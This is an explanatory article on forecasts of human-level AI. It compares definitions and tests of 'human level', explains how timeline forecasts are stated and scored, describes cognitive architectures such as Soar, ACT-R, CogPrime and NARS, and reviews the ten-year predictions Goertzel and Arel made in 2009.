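# Human-level AI within a decade: timeline forecasts, cognitive architectures and the record of past predictions

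## What do human-level AI, cognitive architecture and timeline mean?

Human-level artificial intelligence, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is AI that can do the whole range of intellectual work people can do. Around 2009, several developers of cognitive architectures, which are designs for a complete artificial mind, said their systems could reach that level in about ten years if someone funded the work. The claim is hard to judge because researchers define "human level" very differently and because the forecast depended on funding.

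### Four tests of human level

The oldest test comes from the British mathematician Alan Turing. His paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too meaningless to discuss, with a parlour game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. Later researchers mostly simplified this to one machine against one human, with the machine passing if the judges do no better than guessing.

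Machines have passed the simplified version. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) gave each participant five minutes of simultaneous chat with a person and a program. Participants picked GPT-4.5, a language model (a neural network trained to predict text), as the human 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to play a particular kind of person. Without that instruction, it scored 36%, according to UC San Diego's account of the work, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*.

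Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, objected that nobody had followed Turing's rules. They removed the time limit and also ran the man-and-woman game as a benchmark. Interrogators told man from woman in only 16 of 37 games, but they spotted the machine in 36 of 37. The machine was GPT-4-Turbo, an older model than GPT-4.5, and it was told to answer in formal language and in no more than two sentences, which probably made it easier to spot. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, also set no time limit, and had the newer ChatGPT 5.2 play in Finnish, in games that ran from 30 to 100 minutes. They expected it to fail, but the judges gave 17 right answers and 16 wrong ones, with 3 undecided. The sample is small enough that the judges' true accuracy could be about two in three, but even that is far below 36 in 37. Judges often took colloquial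 Finnish as a sign of a human, and only 2 of the 23 assessments made on that basis were correct.

So the year machines passed the Turing test depends on the version of the test, and none of these researchers tested a recent model against Turing's own man-and-woman benchmark. Passing may also have little to do with intelligence. Segersven and Henttonen had the model write its own instructions for the game, which were to be credible as an ordinary person rather than to seem intelligent or helpful. They conclude that the game measures how credibly a player passes as a member of a particular social world.

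In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI, proposed an "employment test", which measures progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* reprints his sample of jobs, which runs from computer programmer, paralegal and marriage counsellor to dishwasher, housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper. Nilsson's answer to colleagues who would call this far too difficult was that humans do all of those things. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) adopted a less demanding goal from the same article, that machines could take over most of the tasks people do for pay. Their roadmap grew out of a workshop in October 2009, so their goal is the standard closest to the ten-year claims in both date and the people involved.

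Surveys of researchers use a stricter definition. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The definition excludes jobs where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and it requires only that the machines be feasible to build, not that anyone use them. If people were still better at even one kind of repair work, HLMI would not have arrived.

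Grace and colleagues asked other respondents a very similar question, about when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. The 50% date for occupations came out about 70 years later, even though occupations consist of tasks and the two dates should therefore be close. Grace and colleagues do not know why they differ. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption, and only the occupations question first had them consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. Either difference may have affected the answers. Whatever the cause, a date from such a survey depends partly on how the question is asked.

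The definition of HLMI has changed over time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, traces an older version to a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in which a machine had only to match an ordinary person's work in most professions. That is a much weaker requirement than beating every worker at every task. The two definitions are easily confused, and a chapter later the review mistakenly attributes the older one to the Grace survey.

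*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the most exact of the four definitions. The institute regularly polls a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every primarily non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Running the system may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The system is compared with how professionals performed in 2025, so the standard doesn't rise if workers later improve. Forecasters have to predict when more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists.

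A system could meet one of these definitions without meeting another. A product that did all desk work better than nine in ten professionals, but cost three times their wages, would meet the panel's definition of AGI. It would not be HLMI, because it would cost more than human workers and could not repair a roof. Whether it passed Nilsson's test would depend on how much of the world's paid work is done at desks. Robots that cleaned, cooked, packed boxes and answered telephones acceptably, but drafted contracts worse than a good lawyer, might well cover most paid tasks and so pass Nilsson's test, while falling short of the panel's AGI. HLMI is the strictest standard in most respects, but it could still arrive before the panel's AGI, because a laboratory might be able to build the machines years before anyone sold them.

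People in the field have not agreed on the order either. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* summarises a poll of 21 attendees at a 2009 AGI conference. They showed little agreement on whether AI would first pass a Turing test, match a third-grader or do Nobel-quality science. They agreed only that superhuman AI would not come before the rest.

### What a cognitive architecture is

A cognitive architecture is a fixed design of memories, learning methods and control that its developers intend to support all of a mind's abilities. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016), in *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, examined 84 of perhaps 300 architectures and found that most surveys treat an architecture as a blueprint for intelligence, meaning a proposal about how a mind represents things and what procedures work on those representations. A designer might, for example, give the system a small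 short-term memory for the current task, a large store of facts, another store of skills, and a rule for choosing the next action. The same parts must then handle chess, shopping and conversation. Only the contents of the memories change between tasks, and the system is supposed to learn those.

Adams and colleagues list 12 requirements, adapted from earlier work by John Laird and a colleague. The first is that new tasks must not require anyone to reprogram the system. It may reorganise itself, even drastically, as long as no programmer intervenes. Later requirements include beliefs about things the system cannot currently perceive, knowledge about its own thinking, and the ability to learn while it works. Adams and colleagues were drawing a contrast with narrow AI, meaning programs built for one job. IBM's Watson beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but moving its technology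 to insurance or call-centre work would have taken substantial reprogramming. They compared this to operating on a person's brain whenever a new sort of task came up.

A cognitive architecture is a base on which developers build particular programs, usually called agents. An agent may use only some of the architecture's features, or may have extra ones written specially for it. Soar, one of the best-known architectures, had no real perceptual system for physical sensors at the time of the review, but Rosie, an agent built in Soar, did. Kotseruba and Tsotsos often could not tell from the publications which abilities belonged to the architecture and which were custom work, so an impressive demonstration may not show what the architecture itself can do. They also found that few projects explicitly pursued AGI, while many others modelled one aspect of thought, such as attention or emotion.

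To build today's language models, engineers choose the general form of one large neural network and an objective, such as predicting the next word of a text. A training procedure then adjusts billions of numbers inside the network to improve its predictions over a huge body of text. Nobody writes a planning component or decides where the network will store the fact that Paris is in France. Developers of large networks rely far more on data and computing power to produce abilities than developers of cognitive architectures, who have to know beforehand which parts a mind needs.

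Kotseruba and Tsotsos left deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, out of their review because, in their view, researchers applied it mainly to practical problems and had no unified framework for intelligence. They still expected it to play some role in later architectures. Developers have since made language models more like cognitive architectures by adding software that supplies memory and tools.

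### How forecasters state a timeline

A timeline is a forecast of when a stated level of AI will arrive. The simplest kind, a single year, is easy to remember and check but leaves out how sure the forecaster is. Turing gave a more detailed forecast in 1950. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer with a memory of about a billion bits would play his imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the correct identification after five minutes. Temtsin and colleagues point out that people have since mistaken this prediction for the test's pass mark. In 1952 Turing said it would be at least 100 years before a machine passed the test itself. The two forecasts need not conflict, since fooling three interrogators in ten for five minutes is easier than passing the test.

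Surveys usually collect several years, each with a probability. The attendees at the 2009 conference gave median answers of 2020, 2040 and 2075 for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that AI would have passed a Turing test. The year a forecaster gives for 50% is their median date. Surveys can also fix the years and ask for the probabilities, but the two methods produce different results even though they should agree. Grace and colleagues used each method with half their respondents, and the 50% date for HLMI was 17 years away when they fixed the probabilities and 34 years away when they fixed the years. They do not know which version is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight.

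A median date is the year by which a forecaster thinks an event is as likely as not to have happened. Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 35% chance by 2035, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2070, and 2035 ends without it. She had given that outcome a 65% chance, so it doesn't prove her wrong, but she has to revise her forecast even if she has learned nothing else. Only 15 of her remaining 65 percentage points lie between 2035 and 2040, so her chance of arrival by 2040 falls from 50% to 15/65, or about 23%, and her median date moves past 2040. If a colleague had given 95% by 2035, he thought the actual outcome had only a 5% chance, so the evidence favours her forecast over his by 13 to 1. If 2040 also passes without human-level AI, that still won't show that her original forecast was wrong, because it gave that outcome a 50% chance. It would take many such forecasts to find out whether the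 things she calls 50% likely happen about half the time.

Some forecasts are conditional, and readers tend to overlook the condition. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100, and a median date of 2050 if it did. Together, these figures imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), not 50%.

The architecture developers made their prediction conditional on funding. If the funding never came, the passing of the tenth year neither confirms nor refutes the prediction, and they earn no credit for it because nobody could test it. How much the funding mattered is unclear. The organisers of the 2009 poll asked 21 people for dates with and without massive extra funding, and the answers differed by only a few years. The extra funding was $100 billion in most copies of the questionnaire and, because of a typing error, $1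 billion in others. Hypothetical answers from so few people are weak evidence, but they do not suggest that a lack of money was the main thing holding the field back.

Forecasters may also mean different events by the same term. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, when it is widely used in products, and when it measurably affects the economy. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into higher productivity across whole sectors, but software can spread much faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

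### The date and the method

The ten-year claim predicted both that human-level AI could arrive around 2019 and that a cognitive architecture would achieve it. Other people have made one of these predictions without the other. Turing predicted a timeline of fifty years and gave a memory size, but that sentence doesn't say how to write the program. Nilsson argued for a method, a general-purpose system with modest built-in abilities that people could then teach any of thousands of jobs, but his employment test has no date.

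The architecture developers could be right about the year and wrong about the method, or the reverse. The first would have happened if a large trained network had passed Nilsson's test in 2019, and the second will happen if one of their architectures passes it in 2060, four decades later than they predicted. A missed date is therefore weak evidence against a design, particularly one that went unfunded, and rapid progress by other means is no evidence for it.

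Researchers can test the method before a predicted date arrives by checking what an architecture already does against a list of requirements like the one Adams and colleagues used. However, Laird and his colleague warned that an architecture that meets some of the requirements may not be extendable to the others while still meeting the original ones. Partial success is therefore hard to interpret. A system that meets six of the twelve requirements may be halfway to human level, or its developers may have to start again to meet the seventh.

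## How is a cognitive architecture meant to produce general intelligence?

Designers of cognitive architectures expect general intelligence to come from a fixed set of mechanisms that run many times a second over a large store of knowledge. Three well-known architectures, Soar, ACT-R and CogPrime, differ most in what happens when the system's knowledge doesn't determine its next step.

### Soar

Soar dates from the early 1980s. In *A primary analysis of the Soar architecture* (1991), its developers Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues examined it as a basis for general intelligence. Soar has a working memory, which holds the current situation, the goals and any intermediate results, and a long-term store of if-then rules. These rules supply the knowledge for choosing and carrying out an operator, which is a single step such as moving a block, adding two numbers or looking up a fact. In many other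 rule-based programs, each rule is itself a possible action, and the program picks one.

In the Soar manual's example, three blocks, A, B and C, sit side by side on a table, and the goal is to stack A on B and B on C. At the start of a cycle, new information from the senses or long-term memory enters working memory. All the rules that match the situation then fire in parallel. Some rules propose operators, six in this case because each block could go on top of either of the other two. Other rules compare the proposals and record preferences, for example that one move is better than another. A fixed decision procedure uses these preferences to select one operator, further rules carry it out, and the cycle starts again.

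If Soar has rules for proposing the six moves but none for comparing them, the tie causes an impasse, and the architecture automatically creates a substate, a separate workspace for resolving it. The same cycle runs inside the substate, where Soar can simulate each move before making it. Putting B on C leaves only one more move, whereas after any of the other five, the block just moved has to move again. Soar records a preference for putting B on C, which breaks the tie, and deletes the substate. If the substate reaches an impasse of its own, Soar creates another substate beneath it. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, describes two other common causes of an impasse: no rule proposes anything, or Soar has selected an operator but lacks the rules to carry it out.

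Soar uses a process called chunking to store what it has worked out. It traces back through the rules that fired in the substate to find which features of the original situation the result depended on. Those features become the conditions of a new rule, and the result becomes its action. When the same situation comes up again, the new rule fires at once, without a search. If nothing in the reasoning tested the colour of the blocks, the rule will apply to blocks of any colour. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) likens this to a program that updates its own source code.

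Much of Soar's claim to generality rests on impasses. Soar uses substates, rather than a separate planning module, to plan, divide a task into smaller ones and predict what another agent will do. The architecture provides the workspace for this but not the knowledge. To look ahead in the blocks task, Soar needs rules that describe what happens when a block moves, which somebody has to write or the system has to learn.

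Soar also has a semantic memory for facts and an episodic memory, which stores snapshots of past situations. To show how these work together, Laird describes a puzzle that a Soar agent can follow. It asks the agent to imagine the word "WOW", turn it upside down, and say when the agent last saw the sister of the person the new word names. A spatial component rotates the image and recognises "MOM". Semantic memory supplies the word's meaning and then who the mother's sister is, and episodic memory supplies the most recent meeting with her. Rules start each step by placing a request in working memory.

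### ACT-R

ACT-R's designers mainly wanted to explain human thought, so they gave the architecture human limits. *An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, 2004) describes modules for vision, hand movements, goals and declarative memory (memory for facts). Each module communicates through buffers, each of which holds only one item at a time. ACT-R's rules respond only to what is in the buffers, much as a person is aware of a fact they have just recalled but not of everything else they know. Only one rule can fire in each cycle of about 50 milliseconds.

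Suppose a pupil is adding a column that contains a 3 and a 4. The goal buffer holds the goal of adding that column. A rule that matches this goal sends a request to declarative memory, which searches many stored facts in parallel and places one of them, 3 + 4 = 7, in the retrieval buffer. Another rule then matches the retrieved fact and writes down the 7. In *ACT*, Anderson (1996) uses a similar example in which a rule can also set a subgoal, such as dealing with a carried digit.

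When several rules match at once, ACT-R compares their utilities. In the 2004 version, a rule's utility is PG − C, where P is the estimated chance that the rule will achieve the goal, G is the value of the goal and C is the expected effort, usually measured in time. If G is 20, a slow rule with a 90% chance of success and a C of 5 has a utility of 13, while a quick rule with a 60% chance and a C of 1 has a utility of 11. Random noise affects the choice, but at the usual noise setting ACT-R would choose the slow rule about 98% of the time. It revises P and C as it gains experience with each rule.

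A similar calculation determines which facts come to mind. Each fact has a base-level activation, B, that rises with use and falls with time:

B = ln(t₁^−d + t₂^−d + … + tₙ^−d)

Here t₁ to tₙ are the times since each past use, and d is the decay rate, which modellers normally set to 0.5. For a fact used 1, 10 and 100 seconds ago, the three terms are 1, 0.32 and 0.1. They add up to 1.42, which has a natural logarithm of about 0.35. The most recent use contributes ten times as much to the sum as the oldest.

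ACT-R uses a fact's activation to predict whether it will be recalled. The chance of retrieving the fact is 1/(1 + e^(−(A − τ)/s)), where A is its total activation, τ is a threshold and s is the amount of noise, typically about 0.4. The threshold differs from model to model. If it is 0 and the context provides no cues, the fact in the example has a 70% chance of being retrieved, and retrieval takes about a quarter of a second. After another 100 seconds without use, the chance falls to about 4%.

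Context can help retrieve a fading fact. Items in the current goal, such as the 3 and the 4, pass activation to the facts they are associated with, but an item associated with many facts passes less to each. The table continues the example with typical association strengths.

| Situation | Activation | Chance of recall | Time if recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the latest use | 0.35 | 70% | 0.25 s |
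| 100 seconds later, no cues | −1.33 | 4% | 1.32 s |
| 100 seconds later, two cues linked only to this fact | 0.67 | 84% | 0.18 s |
| 100 seconds later, two cues that each link to three facts | −0.42 | 26% | 0.54 s |

Anderson justifies these equations on the grounds that memory should favour whatever is most likely to be useful. He cites a study of *New York Times* headlines in which the word "AIDS" had a 1.8% chance of appearing on any given day, but a 75% chance if "virus" also appeared. The chance also fell with the time since the word last appeared. A memory that followed the same pattern would have the right facts ready more often than one that treated all its contents alike.

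Experiments support much of this theory. In one, people practised for ten days at recognising sentences such as "A hippie was in the park". They were slower when the person or the place appeared in three of the sentences than when it appeared in only one, and they became faster with practice. Anderson and colleagues report a correlation of 0.986 between the model's predictions and the recognition times.

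The equations do less well elsewhere. Tehranchi, Oury and Ritter modelled people learning a spreadsheet task with 14 parts. Their model matched the first four practice sessions, but they had to modify the retention equation before its predictions of forgetting matched the data. *Understanding ACT-R* (2013), a tutorial by an outsider to the project, makes the broader complaint that no single text defines the theory completely and that parts of it, including the decay rate, vary between sources without explanation. In any case, a close match to human reaction times is evidence that ACT-R describes human memory well, not that it can do most human work.

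### CogPrime and cognitive synergy

Ben Goertzel and his colleagues based OpenCog's roadmap to human-level AI on a design called CogPrime. It relies on several quite different algorithms that share one store of knowledge, the Atomspace. The Atomspace is a large graph whose nodes stand for things, ideas or pieces of code, and whose links stand for the relations between them. Each node or link can carry numbers for how likely it is to be true, how much evidence supports that estimate, and how important it currently is.

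Much of the knowledge that guides action has the form "in this context, this procedure will achieve this goal", with a probability attached. A goal raises the importance of the items related to it, and the system searches for a procedure that is likely to work in the current context. If it finds one, it runs the procedure and adjusts the probability based on the result. If it doesn't, it has to infer an answer from its stored knowledge or create a new procedure.

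Inference uses probabilistic logic, which works with degrees of truth instead of plain true and false. For example, a household robot clearing a top shelf might need to estimate how likely the objects on it are to break if dropped. It has never dropped anything from that shelf, but it has data showing that glass objects make up 80% of the things on the shelf and 20% of the things in the house. The data also show that 90% of glass objects break when dropped, compared with 30% of all objects in the house.

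The robot first needs the breakage rate for objects that aren't glass. Breakable glass accounts for 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 of all the objects in the house. Since 0.30 of all objects are breakable, the other 0.12 must be breakable objects of other materials. Objects of those materials make up 0.8 of the total, so their breakage rate is 0.12/0.8 = 0.15. The chance that an object on the top shelf will break is therefore (0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.15) = 0.75, or 75%. This assumes that glass on the top shelf is as likely to break as glass elsewhere in the house, and that the same is true of other materials. If the family keeps its toughened glass up there, 75% is too high, and the robot couldn't tell that from the calculation.

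CogPrime creates new procedures by evolutionary program learning. It generates many small programs, scores each one on examples, and produces the next generation by varying and recombining the best. It also rewrites programs in a standard form, so it spends less effort testing programs that do the same thing. For instance, it might use a record of past accidents to evolve a short program that predicts whether a falling object will break, based on the object's material and the height of the fall.

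Attention allocation determines what the other methods work on. Items gain importance when they help to achieve a goal, lose some of it while they stay in focus, and pass some to the items they are linked to. This can greatly reduce the number of possibilities to search. If a program learner needs the right combination of three features out of 1,000, there are about 166 million possibilities. If attention allocation cuts the list to 20 features, 1,140 remain.

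Goertzel calls the intended benefit cognitive synergy. Each method on its own soon faces more possibilities than it can search, and he hypothesizes that the others can help at that point because they all use the same graph. Suppose the robot's reasoning stalls because it has no figure for how often glass breaks in a short fall. Program learning can extract a rule from past accidents and add it to the graph, where the logic can use it. If program learning stalls instead, the logic can be used to identify which features probably matter. Soar also responds to an impasse by bringing in more knowledge, but it runs the same decision cycle again in a substate, whereas CogPrime switches to a different kind of algorithm.

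*OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023), which introduces the system's rewritten successor, argues that human-level intelligence has many interdependent dimensions and will defy "simplistic cognitive architectures". That is a reason to combine methods, but it doesn't show that these particular methods will help one another. A shared graph can also spread mistakes. If attention allocation gives the decisive feature too little importance, neither the logic nor the program learner will use it. Researchers could test for synergy by giving the same tasks to the full system and to versions with one component switched off. If there is synergy, the full system's gain should exceed the sum of the components' separate contributions.

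### The Common Model of Cognition and NARS

In 2017 John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom proposed the Common Model of Cognition, an abstract description of what several architectures share. It has five components: perception, working memory, procedural memory for skills, declarative memory for facts and experiences, and motor control. The components run independently and exchange information through working memory, except for a direct connection between perception and motor control. In each cycle, procedural memory selects one action based on the contents of working memory. The action may change working memory, trigger the retrieval of a fact, guide perception or move the body. When the model is applied to people, a cycle takes about 50 milliseconds.

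The model has no modules for planning, language or thinking about one's own thinking. Laird (2022) explains in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* that complex thought is supposed to arise from long sequences of these simple cycles. Learning can add facts and skills and change how readily the system retrieves them, but it can't alter the components or the connections between them.

The model still leaves room for disagreement. Soar's working memory has no size limit, while ACT-R's is a fixed set of buffers, so an ACT-R program often has to store intermediate results in declarative memory and retrieve them later. Soar can use a new rule as soon as it learns it, but ACT-R usually has to learn a rule several times before using it instead of older ones. Laird says these differences make it impossible to convert programs automatically between the two architectures.

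*User-Like Bots for Cognitive Automation* (Gidey, Hillmann and colleagues, 2023) describes the model as an attempt to combine knowledge from all existing architectures. In fact, the model was based on only three: Soar, ACT-R and Sigma, which Rosenbloom helped to develop. These three also share people and ideas. Laird and Rosenbloom worked on Soar with Allen Newell, Anderson took the idea of using rules for skills from Newell's earlier work, and Soar later adopted ACT-R's formula for activation. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence for the model than if three unconnected groups had reached the same design.

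Pei Wang designed NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, on the assumption that a general intelligence will never have enough knowledge or time. It has to work with limited computing power, respond in real time and accept new information on any subject, even if that information contradicts its existing beliefs. NARS therefore gives each belief a frequency, which is the share of the evidence that supports it, and a confidence, which rises with the amount of evidence. With evidence from one white swan, the belief that swans are white has a frequency of 1 but a confidence of only 0.5. With evidence from ten swans, nine of them white, the frequency is 0.9 and the confidence is 0.91. Confidence never reaches 1, so new evidence can always change a belief. NARS uses a single logic for learning, planning and reasoning. Tasks compete for processing time, and NARS gives the best answer it has found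 so far, which it may later replace with a better one. The disadvantage is that it may answer before it has considered its most relevant knowledge.

### Forty years of architectures

These designs belong to a much larger field. Kotseruba and Tsotsos began with 195 architectures from surveys, online catalogues and literature searches, and kept the 84 that developers had built and, in most cases, applied to something beyond a simple demonstration. Of those, 49 were still active in 2016. Designs based on symbols and explicit rules were especially popular from the mid-1980s to the early 1990s. Most new architectures after 2000 were hybrids, which combine symbols with methods such as neural networks. Designs whose behaviour emerges entirely from networks of simple units remained a small group.

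To qualify for the review, an architecture generally needed mechanisms for perception, attention, choosing actions, memory and learning. Kotseruba and Tsotsos also cover reasoning. This requirement is easy to meet, however, and shows little about how well the mechanisms work. Only a few projects, including Soar, ACT-R, NARS and CogPrime, explicitly aimed at general intelligence. Others were as specialised as ARDIS, which inspects surfaces for defects, and MusiCog, which interprets and composes music.

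The review counts more than 900 practical projects, or about 11 for each architecture. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* lists robotics, military simulation and tutoring software among the main applications. Soar's largest system, TacAir-Soar, dates from the 1990s and has more than 8,000 rules. Its achievement was substantial but limited to a single profession. It flew simulated versions of all the US military's tactical missions for planes, changed its plans mid-flight and communicated in standard military language.

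The projects are hard to compare, and researchers have seldom run several architectures on the same tasks. Kotseruba and Tsotsos attribute the difficulty to the lack of a clear definition or general theory of cognition, so each project started from its own assumptions. Checklists of required abilities, such as Newell's, show whether a system has an ability, but not which system is better at it. Kotseruba and Tsotsos aimed to give a neutral overview and did not try to decide which approach was best. After 40 years of work, it was therefore still hard to say which designs were closer to general intelligence.

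### Where would the knowledge come from?

A cognitive architecture starts with almost no knowledge. Soar's manual states that Soar cannot solve any problem until someone adds procedural knowledge, and that the names in its working memory have no meaning to the architecture. A programmer could call blocks "chandeliers" throughout a program and Soar would behave the same way. Any knowledge of real blocks has to come from the system's rules, stored facts or sensory input.

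The amount of knowledge required is large. Anderson's group needed about 500 rules to simulate how people write recursive programs, a single topic in computer programming. He cites estimates of thousands of rules for competence in mathematics and tens of thousands for competence in language. Goertzel recalls that by the late 1970s and early 1980s he had become disillusioned with rule-based AI because encoding everything a human-like mind needs in handwritten rules seemed absurd to him.

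Designers can avoid it by loading Soar's semantic memory from existing databases, such as the dictionary-like WordNet, or by teaching the system. Rosie, the Soar agent mentioned earlier, has learned more than 60 games and puzzles, including the goal and legal moves of each, from instructions in ordinary but restricted English. Chunking turns reasoning into fast rules, but only after the reasoning succeeds, which requires other knowledge. *NL2GenSym* (2025) used language models to write Soar rules from natural-language descriptions, and *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models* (2026) examined language models as translators for both architectures. If that approach works, much of the knowledge will come from a trained neural network, and the architecture will organise it.

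Perception poses a similar problem. In 2004 ACT-R did not process raw images or sounds. Anderson and colleagues modelled roughly how long perception takes and what information it produces, and they acknowledged that this approximation would fail in places. Soar can reason about the positions and shapes of objects, but it has no built-in way to learn new perceptual categories. A programmer who gives the system a list of blocks has already solved part of the problem, because the system never has to discover that the scene contains blocks or that the blocks matter.

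### Do the parts add up?

In 2022 Laird rated Soar on 15 abilities that he considered important for human-level agents. He gave it a "yes" on eight, including real-time operation and planning, and a "partial" on five, including language and learning from experience. He gave it a "no" on having a sense of self and on common-sense knowledge. After 40 years of work on Soar, he still felt that essential elements were missing, though he wrote that an optimist might conclude it was well past halfway.

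He offered two explanations. One is that the ratings record whether an ability exists, not how broad it is. Soar can plan, but it has shown this only on certain tasks with certain kinds of knowledge, so a harsher judge would change many of the "yes" ratings to "partial". The other is that Soar cannot "bootstrap" itself from the architecture and some basic knowledge into an agent that is capable across a wide range of tasks. Even Rosie makes little progress without close human guidance, and it cannot form new abstract concepts on its own.

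The second explanation suggests why adding components might not produce generality. A planner needs a suitable description of the situation, a learning method needs relevant features, and a memory needs a good cue. If the system can't form new concepts, it will lack all three whenever it meets something truly unfamiliar. Every component will then fail for the same reason, and another planner or a larger memory wouldn't help. Gidey and colleagues make the related point that a system built on a cognitive architecture doesn't necessarily show cognitive behaviour. One of their examples is Virtual Mattie, a 1996 program that organised seminar schedules by email. It had mechanisms for goals and attention, but too few cognitive abilities to meet their standard.

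The designers disagree about what would close the gap to general intelligence. Anderson argued in 1996 that intelligence is "no more than the sum of its parts", but that it has a great many parts. On his account, people acquire knowledge one small piece at a time, by taking in facts from their surroundings and imitating examples of how to solve problems, and their thinking is complex because the world they learn from is complex. If he is right, an architecture with simple learning mechanisms would mainly need more experience and better access to it. Goertzel argues that the gains come from interaction between components, so the components could look unimpressive separately and still work well together.

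Laird's experience with Soar counts against the idea that the quantity of knowledge alone is enough. Soar's memories have held tens of millions of rules, facts and episodes without slowing it below real-time speed, but its agents still need heavy supervision on new tasks. Anderson could reply that this knowledge may not be varied enough, and that no one has yet given an architecture anything like a child's range of experience. Goertzel's answer is harder to assess because, even if he is right, he would expect weak results from separate components or an incomplete system.

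## Who predicted human-level AI from cognitive architectures within a decade, and what happened?

Ben Goertzel, the designer of CogPrime, and Itamar Arel, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Tennessee, both said in 2009 that human-level AI was about ten years away if someone paid for the work. By 2019 nobody had built it, and OpenCog, the open-source project implementing Goertzel's design, had not produced anything with the abilities of a toddler. For most of that decade Goertzel had much less money than he had asked for, so the missed date alone is weak evidence against his forecast, and his reasons for expecting success are easier to check.

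### The forecasts and their conditions

| Forecaster | Forecast | Money required | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goertzel, in OpenCog's early years | Human-level AGI "reasonably likely" in 3 to 10 years | $10 million a year would be ample, and $1.5 million might do | About 2020 |
| Goertzel, 2009 | 80% chance within ten years | About $3 million a year | 2019 |
| Goertzel, 2009 | 70% chance within twenty years | Existing funding | 2029 |
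| Arel, October 2009 | "Baby" AI in three years, human level in ten | $10–15 million | 2019 |
| Goertzel, 2010 | Toddler-level AGI in about five years, or eight at the slow end | $25 million in the US | 2018, if the money had come at once |

Peter Voss, who ran his own AGI company, made a similar ten-year forecast around 2010. So did J. Storrs Hall, an AI researcher who worked with Goertzel and Arel on the roadmap by Adams and colleagues.

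Arel doesn't fit neatly in this group because his main project, DeSTIN, was a layered network that learned to recognise patterns in images, which is closer to deep learning than to Soar or ACT-R. The OpenCog project planned to use DeSTIN for vision. If Arel had built human-level AI by 2019, much of that success would have been due to trained networks.

The estimated cost of success varied from $4.5 million (three years at $1.5 million a year) to $100 million (ten years at $10 million a year). Whether the developers ever got adequate funding therefore depends on which figure is used. The $25 million plan covered only toddler-level AI. Goertzel expected the step from there to an artificial scientist to be fairly short, but he did not include it in the budget.

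In the comment where he gave the range of 3 to 10 years, he acknowledged that he had no proof the design would work and no rigorous calculation behind the dates. He would still consider the work roughly as worthwhile if the estimate was wrong by a factor of five, which would turn ten years into fifty. A factor of ten would make him think about brain scanning, quantum computing or a completely different design. A funder choosing between OpenCog and another project would have cared much more about the difference between ten years and fifty.

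The 70% forecast is the easiest to score because a miss couldn't be blamed on a lack of money. It has about three years left. A language model could reach human level by 2029, which would make the date right without showing that CogPrime works.

### Why ten years seemed enough

Goertzel set out his reasoning most fully in 2010, just after he and his co-authors finished a 900-page book on the design. He thought that existing computers were powerful enough, that the design was essentially complete, and that the whole system should reach human level if its parts worked roughly as expected. The remaining work, in his view, was a large amount of programming and several research problems, each about as hard as a PhD thesis. On these assumptions, the date depended mainly on how many good programmers worked on the project and for how long, which is why his forecasts came with budgets.

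Goertzel's 2010 budget was for a team of 33: 10 AI programmers, 5 programmers to make the software run efficiently across many machines, 5 people for robotics, 5 for virtual worlds, support staff, a business manager, himself and his long-time collaborator Cassio Pennachin. At an average of $130,000 each, salaries would cost about $4.3 million a year, which he rounded up to $5 million to cover hardware and an office. In a cheaper country, with more local staff, he thought he could do it for $2 million a year. The system would start as a toddler, in a robot or a virtual world, able to respond sensibly to an instruction such as "Build me something surprising out of blocks," and the team would then teach it.

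Goertzel had been refining the design since about 1996, and he estimated that his teams had already implemented about 40% of it, mostly the parts that were useful for commercial projects at his company Novamente. He warned that 40% of a brain does not give 40% of a brain's abilities. This is a reasonable explanation for unimpressive results, but it also meant that poor results from an unfinished system could never count against the design, and that potential funders had little evidence for judging the design until someone had paid for the rest.

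Even if the team was quite likely to solve each remaining problem, it was less likely to solve them all. If there were ten problems, and the team had an independent 90% chance of solving each one in time, its chance of solving all ten would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The ten is only an illustration, because Goertzel did not say how many problems there were, but his 80% forecast required nearly everything to go well. It also required the finished parts to produce general intelligence together. This was the cognitive synergy hypothesis, which nobody had tested on a complete system.

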